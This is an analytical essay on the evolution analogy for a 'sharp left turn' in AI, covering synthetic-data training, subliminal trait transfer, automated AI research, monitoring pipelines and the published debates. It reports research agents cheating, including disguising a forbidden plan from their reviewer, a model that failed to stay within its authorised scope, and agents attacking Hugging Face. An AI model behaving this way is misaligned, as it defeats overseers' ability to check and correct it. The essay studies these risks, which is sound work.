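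Training on AI-made data can be very effective when a good judge checks the data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned much more from the verified part of some AI-made data than from unverified data. In some settings, the verified part worked better than a full human-written dataset.

Pope also expects a limit on what an AI can gain by refining data it already has. Even if a model has read everything about a virus, filtering its own essays will not reveal how the virus behaves in a new host. To get past this limit, an AI would have to run experiments. Pope imagines one that gathers and analyses biological data in a very fast cycle that puts it well ahead of human scientists.

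### What one model passes to the next

Without a judge, the loop can make models worse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes model collapse as performance that falls with each training cycle until the model is useless. Definitions vary, and the paper itself uses a milder one, in which a model does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data.

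One cause of model collapse is that random samples can miss rare things. If a fact appears in one document in 1,000 and the next model trains on 1,000 documents drawn at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case that model cannot pass it on. Small villages can lose a craft the same way. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes recovery as nearly impossible once a model has collapsed, and covers attempts to prevent collapse by adding real data during training. Developers cannot avoid the problem just by refusing to make synthetic data, because the web already contains a lot of AI writing.

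Judges select for quality, but other traits may come with it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then trained a "student" model on the rest. When they asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answered "cat", although the word never appeared in that training data.

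The effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to a cheap training method that keeps the original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and α sets the size of the correction. The rank r is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, a rank of 8 means learning 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Transfer was weak when the rank was very low or very high, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

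It also depended on the student's standing instructions. Before training, a small Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only about 13% without them. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way for a trait to spread.

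Other findings make the effect harder to dismiss. Cloud's team found it reliably in models they trained through OpenAI's service, whose methods OpenAI does not disclose. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that transfer in small models grew stronger as pretraining went on. Nief's team saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports it in a Llama model, where adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made it 1.3 times as strong. The students also picked up traces of how the researchers had created the teacher's bias. Those traces may help developers audit training data, since reading a list of numbers does not reveal a bias such as a love of wolves.

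Pope thinks models get their values and goals mostly from their data, so changing the data is riskier than changing, for example, the formula for weight updates. He still considers the risk manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations, and models already train on an enormous variety of internet text without any part of it making them misaligned. He is less sure about the long-term effects of training models on the outputs of earlier models.

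His argument from variety is weakest for that case. The internet has millions of authors whose quirks partly cancel out, whereas a model's outputs all share one author's quirks. If those outputs go through the same judge for several generations, whatever the judge overlooks can build up. This is closer to human culture than ordinary pretraining is, because each generation learns from what the last one produced. But developers can inspect the data between generations and discard it, as they can with an agent's notes.

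### How much of AI research AI does

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used a scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Claude "led" work rated AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, which means AI at least did large parts of it under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured reached AL5.

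A share of the work is different from a gain in speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts to set the pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the slow part at Anthropic is now people reviewing code.

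The evidence behind the index is also weak. Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to be only a quirk of the ratings, but the exact figure is not very reliable.

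In November 2026, METR, an outside group, concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR interviewed staff and saw internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to tell by how much. He also relayed METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic redacted much of the report, including what was driving the speedup, so outsiders cannot check how much of the doubling came from AI and how much from extra computing power or staff.

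OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people choose the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

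Doing a task well is easier to measure than choosing the right task. Anthropic ran one test of its own models that bears on choice, and therefore on what Byrnes calls discernment. The test compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

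All of this comes from companies with an interest in impressing customers or investors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, because it depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. The centre warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

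### Whether the research loop sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research without the speedup becoming self-sustaining. A better model might help researchers find a few improvements, which lead to a slightly better model and even fewer improvements. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this as a reproduction number, like the one for a disease. The effects of an improvement grow over later development cycles if the number is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be rapid when it is well below 1.

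Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a rough estimate of whether the loop sustains itself. Their condition is

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

"Efficiency" here means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training computation. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs such as staff and computing power. Efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. For capability, the estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and takes the last factor to be about 6.5.

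The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive with Claude, and the index had risen by 16 points since the company launched its coding agent. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. Multiplying this by 6.5 gives 0.56, well below the 1 that the loop must exceed to sustain itself.

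If we treat 0.56 as a reproduction number, a 10% improvement leads to a further 5.6%, and each later gain is 56% of the one before. The total therefore levels off at about 23%, which is still a useful increase over the original 10%.

The inputs are uncertain enough to change the answer.

| Assumptions | Product |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' own | 0.56 |
| Productivity gain of two times instead of four | 0.28 |
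| All of the fourfold gain came in the last nine points | 1.0 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.2 |

A twofold gain is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They also believe the effect of each extra point has been growing, so an average over 16 points may understate the current effect. The tenfold figure for efficiency comes from another estimate they cite. But research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the product. "Not yet self-sustaining" is the best reading of these numbers, but it is far from certain.

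Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training needs two processes that cost the same, and AI learns to speed up only one. The total cost would fall by half at most, then stop falling. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is better at some parts of the work, especially those where a program can check the result, than at others.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms from the broad skills useful in the rest of the economy, and think the narrow skills are more likely to accelerate first. This fits Pope's expectation that gains from the research loop would be less general than the human ones. An AI that excelled only at speeding up training code would not be enough for a sharp left turn. But Cunningham and colleagues allow that a narrow system could still find an algorithm that makes broad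 learning much easier.

### The dispute over an overhang

Pope grants that both routes resemble culture, since each feeds the products of one generation into the next. He expects a smaller jump than the human one because neither route would suddenly release a similar overhang.

AI research wastes more computation than he supposed. He doubted that all the tuning behind GPT-4 used as much computation as its final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computation on final runs and 90% on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If developers could somehow put all of that into final runs, those runs would have ten times as much computation. That is far less than a factor of a billion, and since training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, it amounts to about a year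 and a half of ordinary growth.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz thinks that Pope has described the same mechanism humans use. He compares AIs that do AI research to people working out how to teach others, and AIs that seek out training data to people preparing lessons for their children. He asks what would happen if an AI could suddenly do a human researcher's work, at machine speed and in many copies. Even if AI took over the work one role at a time, he expects the transition to take a few years at most. To him that "seems like a sharp enough left turn", since the information age has lasted decades, industrial civilisation centuries and farming millennia.

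Pope replied that a sharp left turn also requires alignment to fail. This answers only half of the objection, because Mowshowitz had also identified a possible overhang in the computing power that could run AI models as researchers if they were good enough. The only obstacle is the models' unreliability, and overcoming it could put an enormous workforce to use.

So far companies have used more of this resource as the models have become more reliable, which leaves less of it for one sudden release. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, and Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August. A large workforce of agents would also compete for the computers needed to run experiments, as 30,000 chemists would compete for ten laboratories.

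Pope therefore seems right that AI research has no known overhang as large as the human one. But developers could lose control of events without a billionfold jump. Compressing 20 years of research into two would leave people a tenth of the time to notice mistakes. Mowshowitz's comparison holds up on that point, even if his analogy with culture does not.

### Whether alignment techniques carry over

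Pope's case that a fast takeoff need not become a sharp left turn depends on his prediction that none of eleven recent advances in capability would ruin any of the eight alignment techniques he compared them with. For example, he expected reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers supply the reward, to transfer well when developers changed how much data they used for a model of a given size. He thought a new architecture that looked things up in a database might upset the technique's settings, but that ordinary engineering could fix this. He made an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure.

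He also pointed out that the researchers behind these advances had made no particular effort to keep the techniques working. He urged people to measure the interference directly by picking a technique and an advance at random and testing them together.

Mowshowitz objects that this evidence comes from systems of similar ability, whereas the worry is about much more capable ones. He thinks current alignment has gaps that are tolerable now but would be frightening in a far more powerful system. Pope replies that he was claiming only that AI-driven research will not cause misalignment merely because AIs do it. He argues that if AIs make the same sorts of advances as people, only faster, alignment techniques should work about as well as they do now.

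The best recent test comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For up to 48 hours, each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the scores and tried again. The agents shared their results on a forum.

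The researchers scored each method on each test by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on one test and none on another scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

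In all ten cases, the leading method also reduced the bad behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held when the researchers applied the selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. That supports Pope, although even the larger models were small.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. An agent cost $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, and that difference may matter more than the difference in skill.

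Chen and colleagues then had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the capabilities index, prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. Sonnet took about 60 hours and used about 2,400 examples to bring the early version to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the two models are only two points apart on the capabilities index. The researchers also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the interference that Pope most needs to rule out.

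OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra is less encouraging. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI had good reason to want the model to stay within that scope and presumably applied its usual techniques, but they did not carry over well enough.

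But people found the problem before the release and acted on it. The AI in Soares's OpenMind story passed all its tests, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra did not. Its failure looks more like the kind of interference that Pope expected, though it was not yet known when the news broke whether ordinary engineering could fix it. The reports do not show that greater capability caused the lapse. Withholding a model protects only the public. The model can still do damage inside the company or during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they attacked Hugging Face.

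### Whether human review keeps pace

People now see little of the work done by Anthropic's agents, according to the company's figures. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, usually within seconds. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews records of completed work and flags about 100,000 a week, of which around 50 reach a person. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two in every 1,000 records, which implies that it reviews 50 to 100 million a week and that people see about one in every one or two million.

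Nobody could read 50 million records a week, and most of them are surely routine. Behaviour that the monitors recognise is corrected within seconds, but an unfamiliar problem continues until a person happens to notice it. The faster research moves, the more can go wrong before then.

Anthropic's code review queue is reassuring in one respect, because it means people are still holding up changes they have not checked. But the queue also slows the company down, and the obvious way to shorten it is to have AI review more of the code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track whether their ability to oversee AI research is keeping up with the research itself. In one sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computation for safety.

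Automated safety research might help close the gap, but the agents doing it sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In a few, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. However, the reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

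Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment research will improve more slowly than capability research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempted fix would take days to test.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, describes a danger that remains even if no AI cheats. Each generation of AI would help people align the next and assess its safety. Much of that work has no clear test of success, so it could contain errors that seem correct to both the AI and the people checking the work. Those people would then confidently release the next generation, which would help assess the one after it. As with the sign error in the physics answers, repeating the process could spread the mistake while every reported score improved.

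## Does a difference in mechanism make the human case irrelevant?

Agents that share notes and models that train on one another's outputs resemble human culture in some ways. Whether that should worry anyone depends on what we can learn about AI from human history. Pope thinks we can learn nothing from it. He argues that if people understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and AI development lacks that mechanism, then nobody forecasting AI has any reason to mention evolution, even as an illustration.

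### Landmines for hubcaps

Pope defends this inference with a story about cars. In it, engineers have built prototypes that cannot yet carry as much as one strong person. Someone warns that larger versions will burst into flames, citing an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes exploded. The engineers investigate and find that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and used armed landmines as hubcaps.

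Pope says other manufacturers can learn almost nothing from this, since they can easily avoid landmines. Studying EVO-Inc. too closely might even mislead them. Its crash records would show metal flying from the wheels at great speed, so a careless engineer might put armour between the wheels and the driver, which would not stop the fuel tank from igniting. The landmines stand for a slow outer loop that gives a fast inner loop enormous power and then discards the inner loop's work.

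In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz extends Pope's story. He says that if a company with landmines for hubcaps had dominated the market and built the world's best cars, that would be important evidence about whether companies notice obvious dangers. Pope replied that this assumes clowns and ordinary manufacturers make mistakes for the same reasons. Natural selection isn't an organisation, so its results can't show how organisations fail. Pope is right about that, but his story assumes that the engineers have inspected the wheels and know exactly what exploded, and nobody knows the cause of the human leap that well.

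Disasters also tend to have several causes. If a house burns down because a gas lamp set fire to the curtains, a neighbour with electric lights needn't worry about gas lamps, but her curtains would still burn. In the human case, one cause was fast-moving culture, which acted like the lamp, and another was that human desires tracked fitness only loosely. AI training could lack the first and still have the second. Even so, developers hardly need to study prehistory to learn that a trained system's goals can be incomplete, because they see examples in their own models.

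### If history had gone differently

Mowshowitz asks what we would think if civilisation had developed over millions of years, with steady gains in capability, and people had consciously pursued their genetic fitness. He says it would be odd if that history didn't make us less worried about AI, so what actually happened must count as evidence for concern. He adds that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from precedent, since the mechanism behind a past event rarely applies directly to AI.

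The reasoning about evidence is sound. If one outcome would lower a probability, the opposite outcome must raise it, though possibly by very little. Physicists would have to rethink gravity if a dropped cup floated, but seeing one fall adds very little to their confidence in it.

Pope replied to Mowshowitz that what happened to humans was almost certain whether or not powerful learning processes have a general tendency to take sharp left turns, because animals were already learning so much that went to waste. He reads Soares as saying that the human outcome was almost certain if this tendency exists and almost impossible if it doesn't.

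Suppose that before looking at human history, someone gives G a probability of 0.3, and that G would make H certain. If q is the probability of H without G, then Bayes' rule gives

P(G | H) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × q)

If q is 0.05, the human case raises the probability of G from 0.30 to 0.90. If q is 0.5, the probability rises to 0.46. If q is 1, as Pope believes, it stays at 0.30.

This also shows that Mowshowitz's thought experiment can be right and still give his argument little support. At a q of 0.99, a slow and fitness-loving humanity would refute G, but the humanity we have raises G's probability only to 0.302. Pope called the imagined history nearly impossible and said it would contradict almost all his models of how optimising processes gain capabilities. Mowshowitz found it fairly easy to imagine, perhaps with a culture that honours people for maximising their fitness. Another commenter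 objected that a world isn't plausible just because someone can write a story about it.

Mowshowitz accepted that if the human outcome was inevitable, people should discuss the mechanisms that made it so rather than cite the outcome. He thinks people cite it because the mechanisms are far from obvious until you see the results. He also said that people take smaller left turns all the time, whenever they gain new knowledge and new ways to act. If so, there are many human cases to learn from, and Pope's explanation covers only the largest. But most of these cases are weak evidence for the kind of turn Soares describes. A person who behaves differently after a promotion, for example, has not suddenly become capable in many new domains.

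### Doubt about the cause

Kulveit's view that nobody understands the human leap well enough makes it hard to set q at 1. Let w be someone's confidence that Pope's mechanism was present and would have produced the leap without any general tendency. If Pope is wrong about this, suppose that H had only a 0.05 chance without G. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

q = w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.05

| Confidence in Pope's explanation (w) | Chance of the human case without G (q) | Probability of G afterwards |
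|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

Pope's explanation greatly weakens the argument even if it has only a 50% chance of being right, because the result then falls from 0.90 to 0.45. But his title says that evolution provides "no evidence", which would require his explanation to be certain.

The confidence w should come from evidence other than the leap itself, such as stone tools and experiments on animals. Otherwise the leap would count as evidence twice. The 0.05 is also only an assumption. Someone who rejects Pope's explanation might prefer another that made the leap likely without any general tendency. Doubting Pope's explanation would then add little support for Soares's view.

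G also combines two claims, that capabilities leap and that alignment then fails. The failure is somewhat easier to explain without a general tendency, because natural selection could not give anyone a concept of fitness. Human history is therefore better evidence that capabilities can leap than that a developer's attempts to shape an AI's goals will fail, although Kulveit's doubts mainly concern the leap.

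### Which lessons carry over

Mowshowitz accused Pope of a double standard, because Pope often cites similarities between people and AIs when they suggest a good outcome. Pope replied that he looks for causes that play the same role in both cases, and that overall similarity doesn't matter. For example, brains don't learn by gradient descent, so other learning rules must be able to compete with it, at least in systems built like brains. Brains also learn from far less data than GPT-4 did, which shows that designs that need less data are possible.

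More learning steps bring more progress in both evolution and AI, but this shared cause can have different effects in each. In AI, Pope infers that performance will keep improving as developers spend more on training. In the human case, culture suddenly made available the results of about a billion times as many steps, so the same principle implies a leap in progress. He also rejects defenses of the comparison that treat programmers as the equivalent of natural selection, because programmers choose training methods for reasons that have no counterpart in evolution.

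This is a sensible way to use a precedent, and stricter than looking for resemblances. It relies on having the right causal model of the human case, so Kulveit's objection still applies. It also suggests looking for a comparison whose causes are closer to those in AI development.

### A designer who goes away

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is too different from AI training for us to draw detailed lessons from it, though he thinks it can illustrate what learning systems in general can do. His *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* replaces natural selection with a fictional designer called Ev, a demigod who is intelligent but not all-knowing. A hundred thousand years ago, Ev tries to make humans with high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and drives such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sweet food. She tests groups of them in Africa, adjusts her design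 until it works well, and then stops intervening.

When Ev returns in 2025, people still like sweet food, but they also drink Coca-Cola and take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Others satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. As Byrnes sees it, the newer pleasures often stimulate the old drives more strongly and directly than anything in her tests did.

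Ev corresponds to a team of AI programmers, and a person's lifetime learning corresponds to training an AI. Ev's absence corresponds to a period in which AIs work things out and act without people understanding or approving the details.

The story raises the same worry without relying on slow selection. Byrnes assumes that human genes barely change while Ev is away, so selection does nothing during that time. Ev also chooses the drives for a purpose and tests them, as a developer would. Her design fails because nobody wants fitness for its own sake, and because people's discoveries give them options that did not exist in her tests. Pope cannot answer this by pointing out that AI developers avoid evolution's wasteful two-level process.

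He also cannot attribute all of Ev's surprise to a single bottleneck that culture removed. Byrnes is confident that if she left for another 100,000 years, she would be even more surprised when she returned, because people are still discovering things.

However, Ev's story retells the same human history with a different beginning, so it is not a second piece of evidence. Real people's drives came from selection, and a competent designer might have chosen better ones. Byrnes replies that many surprises look predictable only in hindsight, and that some AI researchers already propose drives whose dangers seem obvious to him.

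Whether the result is bad also depends on what one imagines Ev wanted. Byrnes claims only that she would not have expected it. He mentions that people could accept such surprises from AIs, as parents do from their children, provided that the AIs have social and moral drives people are happy with. He doesn't think current training produces such AIs by default.

### What supervision changes

Ev does not check on her creations for 100,000 years. This delay creates the feedback gap that slow selection created in the original analogy. If she visited every 20 years instead, she would make 5,000 visits and could adjust people's drives each time. She might notice an early fashion for small families and strengthen the desire for children.

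Frequent visits would not always be enough. South Korea's fertility collapsed in 23 years, so Ev could have missed most of the fall between two visits. She would have to check more often as culture sped up. She would also have to recognise which changes mattered, and people might resist having their desires altered.

Byrnes calls supervision during use "a bigger deal" than testing beforehand. He doubts that testing alone can give much confidence, because an AI that keeps learning will encounter ideas and options that nobody could put in the test. He says he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and still has little idea what humanity will be like in the distant future.

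Byrnes doubts that human supervision will last. When he wrote in January 2025, people still guided AI systems through nearly every important step, so they could respond to each new discovery before the AI went further. He expects this to change once AIs can learn autonomously. Anthropic's staff already see very little of their agents' work, so close human supervision is not guaranteed even before then.

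A commenter thought Byrnes had left out a major reason for hope: Ev gave people a few crude drives, while AI models learn from millions of anecdotes, court judgments and works of philosophy, and developers can write down in detail how they want a model to behave. Byrnes replied that he worries about what happens after AIs begin open-ended learning, which the good behaviour of earlier models cannot settle. The commenter's point shows that Ev is a poor match for how people shape AI goals today, but not whether those goals would last through years of independent learning.

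### Childhood and dog breeding

Some critics prefer to compare training an AI to raising a child. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that gradient descent has more in common with a brain's learning than with natural selection, because both directly alter the network that determines behaviour. They compare selection to training a program that then trains a neural network. The network's quirks would be hard to predict from the outer program's objective, but that is little evidence of how hard they are to predict when you train the network yourself.

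For example, they say, someone who grows up in a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. This is convincing for one generation, but Christian Europe condemned the practice for centuries and it eventually became an ordinary business. If 95% of the people taught the belief in each generation kept it, and only they passed it on, only 36% would hold it after 20 generations. A comparison with one lifetime leaves out the accumulation that Pope and Byrnes consider important.

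Pope makes only a modest claim for this comparison, saying that lifetime learning need not be very informative to be more informative than evolution. The comparison also understates developers' control. Developers choose what to reward in a model, whereas parents cannot choose what a child's brain finds rewarding, which may include cruelty or successful lying.

Selective breeding involves that choice, since breeders decide which animals reproduce and what surroundings they live in. Over many generations, they turned wolves into companions. Dogs have lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. If breeders achieved this while waiting for useful variations to appear, developers who can adjust every weight in a model might do much better.

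But breeders also got traits they did not want, such as the breathing problems common in dogs with fashionably flat faces. More importantly, no dog has ever become cleverer than its breeder and gained the power to rearrange the world. A superintelligent dog might create owners it preferred to real humans. Domestication is evidence that selection can produce friendly behaviour in familiar surroundings, but it does not show whether that behaviour would last if the animal had far more options.

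| Comparison | What it matches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | An outer loop builds a much faster learner | Chosen rewards, direct changes to what the learner knows, and quick correction |
| Ev | A designer chooses drives, and the learners keep discovering new options | Supervision and detailed instruction |
| One human lifetime | Learning directly changes the network that acts | Accumulation across generations, and control over rewards |
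| Selective breeding | People choose the traits and the surroundings | Precise changes to the learner, and a learner that outgrows its breeder |

People can easily pick a comparison to suit a conclusion. A critic of AI analogies complained that Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee that might one day tear off its owner's face. The critic said that a golden retriever would have been an equally valid comparison, but much less frightening.

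### The dispute over the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares used the evolution analogy again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. According to *IABIED Book Review*, they argue that building superintelligent AI in the near future would almost certainly cause human extinction. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that the analogy is a bad guide to how hard alignment is, though a good way to explain to newcomers that a system may behave unexpectedly outside its training.

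MacAskill pointed out that developers try to make AI behave well in new situations, whereas evolution had no aim of producing creatures that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers can test a model in a huge range of environments, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour, and can partly inspect its internal workings. They can also shape it in finer detail than evolution could, and train against a desire for power or reproduction, which evolution often favoured.

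MacAskill took the danger seriously. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he mentioned having put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% to 10%. He supported a wide range of precautions, including ways to slow an explosion in AI capability, but he objected to the book's near certainty.

Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had left out much of the argument. On Gillen's reading, the book uses evolution and examples from AI only to show that training affects a system's goals in complicated ways, which makes alignment difficult enough that fools shouldn't attempt it. The book concludes that alignment is unrealistically difficult because some of these complications are also hard to detect and fix. Some might appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, revised its own goals or built other AIs.

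Gillen also said that MacAskill's list mostly describes what developers can do over a whole project, while the analogy is about a single training run. A commenter doubted that the book draws this distinction and thought few readers would notice it. Gillen conceded that his criticism could be equally unfair if someone applied it to the book. He also conceded that the relevant chapter does not support the claim that complications are hard to fix.

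Gillen's defence makes the book's argument more reasonable, but it also makes the argument rely less on evolution. If the analogy establishes only that training can have unexpected effects, MacAskill already agrees. The remaining dispute is whether developers can find and correct those effects. MacAskill's list is directly relevant to that question, and evidence about it has to come from AI systems.

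Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize and so have a commercial interest in the answer, think such evidence already favours optimism. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, they say, developers made models far more controllable by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this stops working once an AI is strong enough to resist correction, so the methods have to work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp boundary. Microsoft is hard to shut down but cannot conquer the world, and they expect AI to pass through similar intermediate levels of power, with time to correct mistakes. That depends on the problems becoming visible during those stages, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

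They also call the book's theory unfalsifiable, because the book treats friendly behaviour from current models as very weak evidence about their goals. A colleague who brings in home-made cookies could be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

Pope's likelihoods can be applied here too. Suppose again that G has a probability of 0.3, and that today's mostly friendly models had a 0.95 chance of appearing if G is false. If they had a 0.8 chance when G is true, because models behave well until the turn comes, their friendliness lowers the probability of G only to 0.27. If they had a 0.4 chance, it falls to 0.15. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict that models this capable would be so easy to make friendly, which favours the lower figure. But they wrote in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting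 to kill everyone. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack was nothing like a plot against humanity, but "mostly friendly" now needs more qualification.
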